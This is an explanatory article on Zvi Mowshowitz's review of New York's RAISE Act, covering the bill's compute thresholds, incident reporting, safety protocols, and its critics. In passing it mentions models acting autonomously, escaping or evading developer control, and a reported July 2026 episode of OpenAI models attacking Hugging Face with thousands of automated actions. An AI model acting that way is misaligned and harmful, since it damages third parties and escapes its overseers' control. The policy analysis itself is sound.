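# Zvi Mowshowitz's support for New York's RAISE Act

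## The bill, its sponsors and the blogger who read it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires the few companies that train such models to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. In June 2025, soon after the state legislature passed the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its text in *RTFB: The RAISE Act*. He strongly supported the bill, although he judged it "insufficient on its own".

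Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. Mowshowitz read the June text, which is the version the legislature passed. The final law, negotiated with the governor, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Mowshowitz and "RTFB"

Mowshowitz is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic, not a lawyer. He publishes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that is now mostly about AI. The podcaster Nathan Labenz called the newsletter "indispensable" when he introduced Mowshowitz for a twelfth appearance in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*. Labenz is a friendly host, but his praise gives some idea of Mowshowitz's standing among people who follow AI closely.

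Mowshowitz publishes a very long roundup of AI news most weeks. *AI #120*, from 12 June 2025, has 36 headed sections, which start with what chatbots are good for and end with jokes. One regular section, "The Quest for Sane Regulations", covers legislation. He gives some documents their own post, and labels several of those posts RTFB, short for "read the bill" with an expletive before "bill". In April 2024, *RTFB: On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* (Mowshowitz, 2024) discussed a model federal statute one day after the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, announced it. He also used the label for *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, although that post covered a report from a group of US senators, not a bill.

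An RTFB post goes through a bill in order. In the one on RAISE, Mowshowitz quotes or paraphrases a provision, works out whom it would affect and what they would have to do, and gives his opinion, often in the same passage. He asks critics to "please point to the thing that you would have to do" that is not worth doing anyway. For numbers he relies partly on o3-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released that month. He asked it how many companies the bill would cover and whether Hochul would sign it. Readers therefore have to check whether a given sentence contains statute, paraphrase, opinion or a chatbot's estimate.

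The post came after the floor votes of 12 June. Its sample incident report describes a break-in on "Tuesday, June 17, 2025". Mowshowitz also mentioned the bill in *AI #121 Part 2*, his roundup of 20 June 2025, where he answered a claim by Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, that startups would leave New York.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Mowshowitz had already read a larger bill, California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least 500 million dollars, and keep the ability to shut a model down.

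Mowshowitz read the first text that same month, reread the bill as Wiener amended it, and supported it. He began his August 2024 guide to the nearly final version by explaining that anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model, or less than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's, could ignore the bill unless they rented out very large computing clusters. The argument about RAISE a year later also starts with who is exempt. Much of the opposition to both bills rested on what they would do to small companies, and reading the definitions can settle a good part of that dispute.

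He also wrote at length to correct claims about the California bill that he considered false. In *AI #73*, a roundup from the summer of 2024, he explained that few other people bothered to correct such claims and that he worried the strategy behind them might work. This history partly explains the sharp tone of the RAISE post, in which he accuses opponents of telling "the same lies" again.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also commissioned a group of experts to report on how California should regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

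That report came out in June 2025, and Mowshowitz's reaction to it in *AI #121 Part 2* is probably the best guide to why he would strongly support a bill he found too weak. He said he would not read the whole report, though he did read the whole bill. He liked the report's endorsement of transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but complained that it treated transparency as the only tool available and AI as a technology like any other. Still, he called settling for transparency "a bargain that we have little choice but to pursue for now". If governments first learn what the companies are doing, and build the staff and competence to understand it, they will be better placed to choose stronger rules later.

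RAISE fits that bargain, since Mowshowitz describes it as "centrally a transparency bill". The argument depends on the second step, building on the transparency law, because he considers transparency alone insufficient.

### The sponsors

Two Democrats sponsored the New York bill. Alex Bores represented a district on the East Side of Manhattan in the State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes represented part of Brooklyn in the State Senate. Bores had an unusual background for a legislator. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* recounts that he had worked at the data-analysis company Palantir and at startups, and that he held a master's degree. In *The RAISE Act*, Labenz (2025) interviewed Bores a few weeks before the vote, and Bores introduced the bill as an attempt to set a minimum standard for safety practices among large AI developers.

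After the veto in California, neither the federal government nor any state had a law of this kind. Both sponsors said they would have preferred a federal law, but Gounardes complained to Transformer that Congress seemed unable to "legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists".

While the New York bill was pending, Republicans in Congress were trying to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #57* (2025) reported that 260 state legislators from both parties had written to oppose it. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

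Gounardes made a simpler case to the general public. In his statement on the day of the vote, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags. The comparison is a little misleading, because seatbelts protect passengers in ordinary accidents, while the bill is about disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least a billion dollars of damage.

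People often describe RAISE as the successor to SB 1047, which it closely resembles. Both bills set a cost threshold of 100 million dollars, require a written safety protocol, and have the attorney general enforce the law. But RAISE's sponsors left out some provisions that had caused trouble in California, including the duty to be able to shut a model down.

The bill made Bores nationally known, and he ran for Congress in 2026. He lost the Democratic primary that June to Micah Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

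### From introduction to passage

The sponsors introduced the bill in March 2025 and amended it twice before the vote. New York marks each amended version, or "print", with a letter, so the bill that passed is S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly. On the forum LessWrong, where Mowshowitz also posts his work, one reader could not find a clause he had quoted about models that a company makes cheaply by training them on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz had quoted from the current version, print B, where another reader found the clause. The legislature's website made older versions easier to download.

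However, someone who reads only a bill's latest print, even clause by clause, can easily miss what the sponsors gave up the week before. A commenter on Mowshowitz's site noted that print A, of 3 June, still protected whistleblowers and that print B, of 9 June, dropped those protections completely. Mowshowitz's post does not mention the deletion.

Both chambers passed print B on 12 June 2025. Mowshowitz gives the votes by party, and they add up to the totals in Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, a reference page on the bill.

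| Chamber | Democrats (for–against) | Republicans (for–against) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 95–0 | 24–22 | 119–22 |
| Senate | 37–1 | 21–0 | 58–1 |

He calls this overwhelming, which is fair. It is also fair to call the Senate vote bipartisan, since the only vote against came from a Democrat. In the Assembly every opponent was a Republican, and the Republicans there split almost evenly. Both totals were well above the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto in New York (100 members of the Assembly and 42 senators). But the legislature very rarely attempts an override, so the margins gave the sponsors less protection than they might seem to.

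### What happens to a bill after it passes

After a bill passes both chambers in New York, the legislature decides when to deliver it to the governor. A bill that passes in June can be delivered as late as the end of the year. Mowshowitz warned his readers that delivery might take six months. Until then, anyone with an interest in the bill can keep lobbying, and the governor's staff can negotiate with the sponsors before any deadline applies.

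Once a bill is delivered, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it while the legislature is in session, and thirty days when it is not. During the session, an unsigned bill becomes law when the ten days run out. After the legislature has adjourned for good, an unsigned bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025), a post urging people to phone Hochul's office, conflated the two rules by stating that a bill fails automatically after ten days.

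The longer period applied to RAISE. According to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*, the legislature finished its regular business in the early hours of 18 June and had not yet delivered the bill to Governor Hochul. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) noted that the decision could come as late as New Year's Eve and predicted a lobbying campaign like the one against SB 1047. If Hochul had not acted by the end of the year, the bill would have been pocket vetoed, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

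Formally, the governor could only sign or veto the bill. A New York governor can strike individual items from a spending bill but cannot edit an ordinary one. She can, however, threaten a veto and ask for changes. If the two sides agree, she signs the bill as passed, with a memorandum recording the deal, and the legislature passes a second bill in the new year to make the changes. New Yorkers call this second bill a chapter amendment because each bill that becomes law is a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws.

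Hochul signed the RAISE Act with a text that she and the legislature had already promised to replace. Her memorandum set out the agreed terms and continued, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026.

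Chapter amendments are often small repairs, but nothing limits their size. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul's opening offer on RAISE was a complete rewrite, taken almost word for word from SB 53, the transparency law California had adopted that September. An observer could therefore infer from an enthusiastic vote in June that some bill called the RAISE Act was likely to become law, but could infer little about its contents.

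Forecasters at the time mostly addressed the first of those questions. In June Mowshowitz relayed o3-pro's estimate of a 65% chance that the bill would become law in its current form and a 15% chance that it would do so with negotiated chapter amendments. The prediction market Manifold put the chance of any RAISE Act becoming law at 57%. By 8 December that figure had reached 80%. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* pointed out that the market would pay out even on a badly weakened bill, and said its author had no idea how likely a major amendment was. The bill became law with negotiated chapter amendments, the outcome to which o3-pro had given 15%. Mowshowitz's post mentions such amendments only in the line giving that estimate, and otherwise discusses the June text as it stood.

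## What the bill required and how Mowshowitz read it

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is five printed pages long, about three of which are definitions. Mowshowitz told his readers to relax because reading it would "be a breeze". It is mostly easy to read, but he misread or passed over several clauses, and some of those slips change how strong the bill looks.

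### Which companies the bill covered

The bill's duties applied only to a "large developer" of a "frontier model". A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than 100 million dollars. A smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" also counted if a company trained it using a frontier model or its outputs (knowledge distillation) and the computing cost more than five million dollars.

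The bill defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It exempted universities doing academic research. If a company sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took on the duties. Moving out of New York would not have exempted a company whose models still operated there.

Three invented companies show how the tests combine:

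| Invented company | Has it trained a frontier model? | Is it a large developer? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup that spends 20 million dollars training its own model | No | No | None |
| A lab that spends 300 million dollars on one training run of more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | All |
| A company that distills another firm's frontier model for 6 million dollars | Yes | No | None |

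A company that spent $6 million distilling a model would have had a frontier model under the bill, but no duties until it had spent $100 million, which would have taken 17 such models. The distillation rule therefore mattered mostly to the big labs, which would have had to treat a cheaper version of their best model like the original if it cost more than $5 million. Mowshowitz passed on a forecast by o3-pro that by 2029 about six American companies would train frontier models and about six more, perhaps starting with Cohere, would distill them for over $5 million. The six distillers would probably have had no duties under the bill, leaving about six regulated companies rather than twelve.

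Whether the bill covers a lab that spends 300 million dollars on training compute depends on how the lab divides the money. If it trained ten models at 30 million each, it would be exempt, because the June text counts only money spent on frontier models and none of the ten would be one. Mowshowitz described a large developer as anyone who had spent a combined 100 million dollars on training compute, which would include this lab.

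Mowshowitz called the definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". Under it, a company made its own reasonable estimate, using average published prices for cloud computing in the United States. He did not mention the most generous part, which was that only the final training run counted, not experiments or abandoned runs. Using cloud prices was less generous, since a lab that owns its chips may pay less than the published rate.

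A reader on LessWrong noticed that the bill covered a model only if it met both the operations test and the cost test. A model that cost 99 million dollars would be exempt however many operations its training took, and the reader correctly suspected that this loophole would grow as hardware became cheaper. The two thresholds coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once a dollar buys twice as many, a run of 10^26 operations costs only 50 million dollars, and a developer can double its size before the bill applies. Mowshowitz saw that the cost test would usually decide whether a model was covered, but he did not discuss how falling prices would affect it.

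### How high a bar 10^26 turned out to be

Mowshowitz wrote in June 2025 that 10^26 operations would "for a while remain a lot". Based on estimates by the research group Epoch, he thought xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only current model to have passed that mark. According to OpenAI's o3-pro, Gemini Ultra and a few others might just qualify, but he found that highly unlikely.

He offered this as reassurance that the bill would affect few companies. If he was right that only Grok 3 had passed 10^26, xAI was probably the only company that met the bill's definition at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have come under it only when they trained larger models, so his "handful of frontier labs" was a forecast of which companies the bill would cover.

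The bill's compute threshold remained a high bar, as Mowshowitz had predicted. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This weakens the case for the bill Mowshowitz supported, because a compute threshold is useful only if the most capable models are above it, and better training methods had allowed Anthropic to build stronger models below it.

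Kaplan's count and the bill's may not measure the same thing. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The June text doesn't specify which stages count towards the 10^26 operations, although it restricts the cost test to the final run. This difference does not extend the bill's coverage, because a model that stays under 10^26 with every stage included also stays under with some stages left out. A court could reach a higher total only by adding something else, such as the computing used to train a larger "teacher" model.

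In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that one of the smaller Opus models might partly result from distillation. If he is right, Anthropic could have counted as a large developer, and the distillation rule might have covered some of its smaller models too. But the duties applied to each model separately, so Anthropic would have had none for a Claude model that it trained with fewer operations and without distillation, however capable the model was. The final law kept the June text's 10^26 threshold, so this problem remained.

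### What counted as a critical harm

The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars of damage, that a large developer's frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, or an AI model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

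Mowshowitz quoted this definition in full but summarized it wrongly. He said the act has to be autonomous, involve one of those weapons, or be a crime. The June text requires autonomy and crime together. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that did two billion dollars of damage, that would be a crime but not a critical harm, because humans were steering. A market crash caused by a trading model's innocent mistake would not count either, because a person who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, described the risk as "automated criminal activity", which fits the narrower reading.

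Mowshowitz's mistake made the bill look broader than it was. The correct reading supports both his argument that the bill required little of companies and his complaint that it was too weak.

Another LessWrong reader worried that a company could argue that an AI model has no mental states and therefore cannot commit a crime that requires intent. The drafters avoided this problem by asking whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human".

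The bill had an extra test for harm caused by a person using a model, such as a terrorist who built a weapon with its help. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the terrorist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. "Probable" is a demanding standard, because a lab could concede that such an attack was possible and still deny that it was likely. Mowshowitz read the whole definition as a robust way of saying "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That is fair, but the bill set no penalty for a critical harm as such. The definition mattered because the bill's other duties relied on it to determine what a company had to plan against and report, and which risks could bar a release.

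### Safety incidents and the two-sentence report

A large developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours. The clock started when the company learned of the incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Any known critical harm counted. So did four kinds of lesser event:

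- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

The bill required developers to report these lesser events to the attorney general only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which excluded minor incidents such as a routine password theft.

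The report had to include a date, the reasons the event qualified, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Some critics had suggested that writing it would distract a company during an emergency. Mowshowitz answered with a two-sentence sample. The first sentence read, "On Tuesday, June 17, 2025, someone gained unauthorized access to our frontier model." The second said that this made the company "more worried about future unauthorized access". He had no sympathy for anyone who found that too much to write in three days, and noted that 72 hours is a common standard for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

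The sample illustrates the point about length, but it would probably not satisfy the bill, because worry about more break-ins is not evidence of a higher risk that 100 people will die. The company would need to add at least one sentence explaining, for instance, that the intruder could now use the model to help design a pathogen. Finding out whether that sentence is true could take much longer than the minute needed to write it.

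In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported. Under the June text, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the models were frontier models, whether they had acted other than at a user's request, and whether the attack was evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. Engineers and lawyers could argue about the last question for days. The "reasonable belief" rule gave a company some time to investigate, but also some room to delay.

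Mowshowitz defended the reports partly by appealing to "our right to know". The bill required the reports to go to two state offices but had no clause about publishing them.

### The safety and security protocol

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, or SSP. The SSP had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, describe security measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

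The most detailed requirement was that the company describe how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, whether it could evade its developer's control, and whether someone could use it to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk. Mowshowitz thought describing the tests in advance was a very good idea, and he found the other requirements so basic that objecting to them was "laughable".

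He also joked that a company could write an SSP saying that it ran no tests and expected everything to be fine, after which the public might object or the attorney general might sue. Such a document would not have met the bill's requirements, since an SSP had to describe a testing procedure in detail. But he was right that the bill set no minimum score and had no list of approved tests. California's officials later recommended a more demanding approach, with baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

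The company had to publish the SSP, but could redact it where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally controlled information. The attorney general could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The company also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to keep these records for five years after it stopped deploying the model, but did not have to publish them. Once a year it had to review the SSP in light of new capabilities and industry practice, and publish any material changes. Mowshowitz wrote of this review, "Seems wise."

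He made a more important slip in explaining "deploy" as giving outsiders access. The June text also covers a developer's own use of a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. A lab would therefore have needed an SSP before using an unreleased model in its own business, which made the bill stronger on this point than he told his readers.

### The ban on unreasonable risk, and the fines

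Beyond paperwork, the bill required large developers to put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. Mowshowitz commented on the ban only that a company should not release a model like that anyway, adding, "But that's just me."

Most people would agree with him, but the clause deserved more attention because the bill did not define "unreasonable". The company would decide first, and a judge might decide later if the attorney general sued for an injunction, an order to stop. This clause is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's claim that the bill avoided substantial costs even if the state enforced it "maximally and perversely". A hostile attorney general who persuaded a court to delay a major release for several months could cost a lab far more than any fine in the bill.

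The bill also prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements about the required documents, including misleading omissions. Mowshowitz hoped that this "stands to reason". The prohibition also gave the published SSP some force, because a company that knowingly misdescribed its precautions would break the law.

The bill allowed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, even before any harm occurred. Mowshowitz pointed out that the fines did not grow with the damage and that he saw no provision for compensating victims. He read the bill correctly, although victims could still have sued under other laws. The maximum fine for a first violation was less than a tenth of the computing cost of the cheapest model that could by itself bring a company under the bill.

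### What the sponsors removed before the vote

The bill was stricter when the sponsors introduced it. The New York State Senate's original print, from March 2025, differs from the June text in several ways that Mowshowitz's post does not discuss:

| Provision | March 2025 print | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report dangers | Protection from retaliation | None |
| Companies about to become large developers | Had to publish a partial SSP before training | No duties yet |
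| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum fines | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% | 10 million dollars, then 30 million |
| Autonomous crimes | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |

The change to the fines favored the largest companies. The old and new maximums are equal for a lab that has spent $200 million training its frontier models. For a lab that has spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

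One LessWrong reader, who had an older print of the bill, believed that companies about to become large developers would need an SSP before they started training. The reader withdrew the point on learning of print B. Under the June text, a company training its first frontier model did not have to report even the theft of the unfinished model.

The reader of Mowshowitz's Substack who regretted the loss of whistleblower protections was also right that the June text lacks them. It mentions employees only where it allows redactions to protect their privacy. The March print prohibited retaliation against employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who warned the company or the attorney general of an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was breaking no law. The reader dated print A to 3 June, which may be the date of the Senate's copy, since Open States,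 a site that tracks legislation, gives 16 May for the Assembly's.

### His verdict, and why he expected publication to help

Mowshowitz concluded that the bill was "bending over backwards" to spare companies substantial costs and let them choose their own precautions. He thought it was weak but backed it as "an important improvement upon the status quo".

He expected the improvement to come mainly from publication. A company that has to publish its tests and precautions gives outsiders something specific to criticize, and he thought their criticism would push the company to write a better protocol. This could work even if the attorney general never sued anyone.

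He also thought that most of the affected labs already published such plans and would only need to add the tests they intended to run. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, supports him. It counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The survey is also an example of the outside scrutiny he had in mind, since METR could compare the policies only because the companies had published them.

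But if most labs already published their plans, a duty to publish would add less than his argument implies. The bill made a larger change by barring labs from quietly dropping their plans or knowingly misdescribing them. Outsiders can judge the quality of a published plan but can rarely see whether the company follows it. Employees can see that, but the sponsors had removed the bill's protection for them three days before the vote.

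## The industry's objections and his answers

Technology trade groups and investors led the opposition to the RAISE Act. Mowshowitz answered a few of their claims, usually in a sentence or two. He did not respond to several of the more careful critics. Some critics attacked provisions the sponsors had already removed.

### Startups

Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. He was right about the bill's direct duties, which applied only once a company had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models.

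The figure of 9,000 is also doubtful. In a joint letter of 12 May, Chamber of Progress and its allies had counted "more than 2,000" AI startups in the state (R Street Institute, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, 2025).

The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life, including all its research, and concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered." The claim about lifetime spending is partly true, since spending did accumulate from year to year. But research did not count, and a startup that never trained a frontier model would never get closer to the threshold.

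The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, argued more convincingly that New York startups would lose free tools they depend on if the bill led large developers to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and build on. Mowshowitz's answer of "zero" does not address this, because a law can hurt companies it does not regulate.

The AI Alliance's prediction of a "de facto ban" on large open models went well beyond what the bill said. The bill barred a release only if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Open developers would find that standard harder to meet, because they can't recall a model once others have copied it. Whether this is a flaw in the bill depends on how dangerous the models are.

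January also predicted that the bill would "send AI innovators packing". But the bill would still have applied to a lab that moved away and kept offering its models in New York, and the joint letter objected to that reach. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores answered that New York had imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." That precedent is fair evidence about whether companies would leave, but weaker evidence about whether a lab might release a new model in New York a few months late.

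### Whether the legislature rushed the bill

Chamber of Progress also complained that legislators had rushed the bill through without a public hearing. Mowshowitz called this nonsense too. The bill had been public for months and had a floor debate, and he wrote that New York bills do not normally get public hearings. That last point is slightly too broad, since Albany committees sometimes hold them, but the sponsors skipped no required step.

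The bill's history mostly supports Mowshowitz. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* noted that the newsletter first covered the bill in January 2025. Bores later told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second one that December. Some sent detailed comments. He said certain Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to kill the bill.

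The final amendments did come quickly, with only three days between print B and the vote. Critics had little time to catch up with the changes, and several never did. But the amendments mostly weakened the bill, so the haste did the industry little harm.

### Reporting in 72 hours, and Anthropic's complaints

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a list of concerns in June 2025. He thought the definition of a safety incident was too broad and the 72-hour deadline too short, so companies would report too much and lose sight of the serious problems. He also objected that the state might act before a company had a chance to fix a faulty safety plan. Transformer quoted him as calling multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations "a real risk to smaller companies".

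In his post, Mowshowitz answered only the complaint about reporting, which he attributed to "some" without naming Clark. He answered it with the two-sentence sample report. He and Clark wanted different things on over-reporting. Mowshowitz wrote that he would be "very happy to see these systematically written down", while Clark worried about the hours engineers would lose. The bill did not require reports of minor incidents, but a cautious lawyer might well report a doubtful case anyway.

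Bores replied directly to Clark that the bill covered only a small group of very rich companies, that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. He opposed a guaranteed chance to correct violations because he thought it would leave the attorney general with almost no power.

Clark was right that the June text gave companies no such guarantee. His phrase "smaller companies" is misleading unless he meant the smaller frontier labs, which would still have spent at least $100 million on computing.

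### Dangerous models or dangerous uses

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argued in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) that the sponsors were regulating the wrong thing. He wrote that the real danger of a chemical or biological weapon lies in access to the ingredients. He also argued that training a model to behave well does little to stop a determined attacker, and that companies were already moving to safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and monitoring.

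Mowshowitz's post does not address this argument. The bill partly answers it, because it required a safety and security protocol to cover "technical and organizational protocols", which could include filters and monitoring. Governments might do better to control the ingredients, although a state could do both. Those controls would also not address the bill's other category of harm, crimes that an AI model commits on its own.

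Rinehart also asked several chatbots how much work the bill would create for a frontier company. They estimated between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year and between 280 and 1,600 in each later year. He took these figures as a sign that the burden would be heavy and unpredictable. Even the highest estimate is less than a year and a half of work for one employee. At $200 an hour, that work would cost $562,000, or about 0.6% of the $100 million that the smallest covered company would have spent on computing. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but these support Mowshowitz's view of the costs.

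Other opponents focused on liability. In *The Wrong Fix*, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future argued that developers would have to prove they were not responsible when someone misused a model. It compared this to blaming Ford when a criminal drives one of its trucks to the scene of a crime.

The June text did not shift the burden of proof in this way. Its test for harms caused by other people also excluded misuse that a developer could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. A crime committed with a Ford truck would not meet that test, even if it killed 100 people. Mowshowitz's remark that any company meeting the test must have blundered is a short but adequate reply to the Ford comparison.

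He did not address the group's better point, that computing cost is a poor measure of danger. The group asked why a capable model should be exempt because its developer had trained it efficiently. Anthropic's later disclosure that many of its 2026 models used modest amounts of computing strengthens this point. But it is a reason to cover more models, so it fits poorly in a case against regulation.

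### Congress or the states

*Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier 2025), published nine days before the vote, made the most developed legal case against the bill. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, wanted a federal system and thought New York was badly placed to run its own. He argued that because nobody yet agreed on which precautions "appropriately" reduce the risk of catastrophe, state judges with little technical training would have to decide, and their first rulings might bind later courts.

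He also doubted that the attorney general had the staff to enforce the law evenly. A short-staffed office might go after the weakest labs and leave the largest alone. A $10 million fine could ruin a small lab, while a large lab might treat it as a cost of doing business. Companies just below the threshold would have to spend money preparing to cross it. And if other states passed their own versions, labs could face up to 50 conflicting sets of expectations.

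Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied on the same website two weeks later in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). He accepted many of these criticisms but denied that they justified opposing the bill. He argued that every law has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. When nobody knows the best precautions yet, flexible terms also let companies choose the cheapest ones that work. He thought critics should reject RAISE only if they could describe a better law and had some reason to expect Congress to pass it, and he saw little of either.

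In response to the objection that state laws would create a patchwork of rules, Salib pointed out that no state had yet passed a law against catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with others. Later states could copy it, and Congress could still override the state laws if they caused problems.

Salib is convincing about timing but less so about enforcement, because a shortage of money among all regulators doesn't settle whether this one could judge a frontier lab's safety tests. The June text created no specialist office to do it.

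States did mostly copy each other, although California's law came first. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes an "overwhelming convergence" between the two states' laws. Illinois legislators then took up a bill with the same transparency rules plus outside audits, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. These laws are far from 50 contradictory regimes, but each new state can add a requirement, and a lab that operates in every state has to meet all of them.

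Mowshowitz's RAISE post does not discuss whether Congress should act instead. In *AI #123*, his roundup after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, he called the ban "insane" and said it had come "dangerously close to passing". He thus agrees with Salib about blocking the states, but these comments do not address Frazier's doubts about judges and staff. A year later, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Mowshowitz described in *AI #179 Part 2* as "a federalization of the SB 53/RAISE framework".

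### The charge of bad faith

Mowshowitz called the claim about 9,000 startups "pure bad faith Obvious Nonsense" and told readers to treat anyone who said similar things accordingly. The bill's text refutes that claim, along with the claims that every startup would eventually be covered and that developers would have to prove their innocence. Chamber of Progress has little excuse, since the final text, including the threshold, was already public when it urged Hochul to veto the bill.

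But someone who makes a false statement about a bill may only have read the wrong version. Rinehart's article appeared two days after print B and still described outside audits, whistleblower protections and fines based on computing costs, all of which the sponsors had dropped. Even Salib, who supported the bill, wrote on 17 June as if it still required audits. Mowshowitz also made mistakes, although he was reading the right version.

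His advice about "similar things" is also too broad. Frazier's worry about labs approaching the threshold is a reasonable prediction about competition, though it sounds rather like the startup claim. Salib disagreed with Frazier but counted him among the most "intellectually honest" writers on the subject. The disputes over vague standards, open models, enforcement and the compute threshold are real policy disagreements that quoting the bill cannot settle.

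### The 84% poll

Mowshowitz wrote that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, "with admittedly very low salience", meaning that few cared much about it. The figure comes from *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article by the head of the polling firm Beacon Research. The firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025 and found that 8% opposed the bill.

The article is labeled "sponsored content" but names no sponsor, and Shelter did not print the poll question. He described the bill as a requirement to test for catastrophic risks such as "disruptions to our power grid". If the interviewers described it that way and gave no opposing argument, high support is unsurprising. Shelter had also long worked for the campaign arm of the Assembly's Democrats.

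His breakdown by race also looks odd. He reported support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. Those groups can average 84% only if more than half of the voters in them were Hispanic, so either the sample was very unusual or voters outside those groups were much less supportive.

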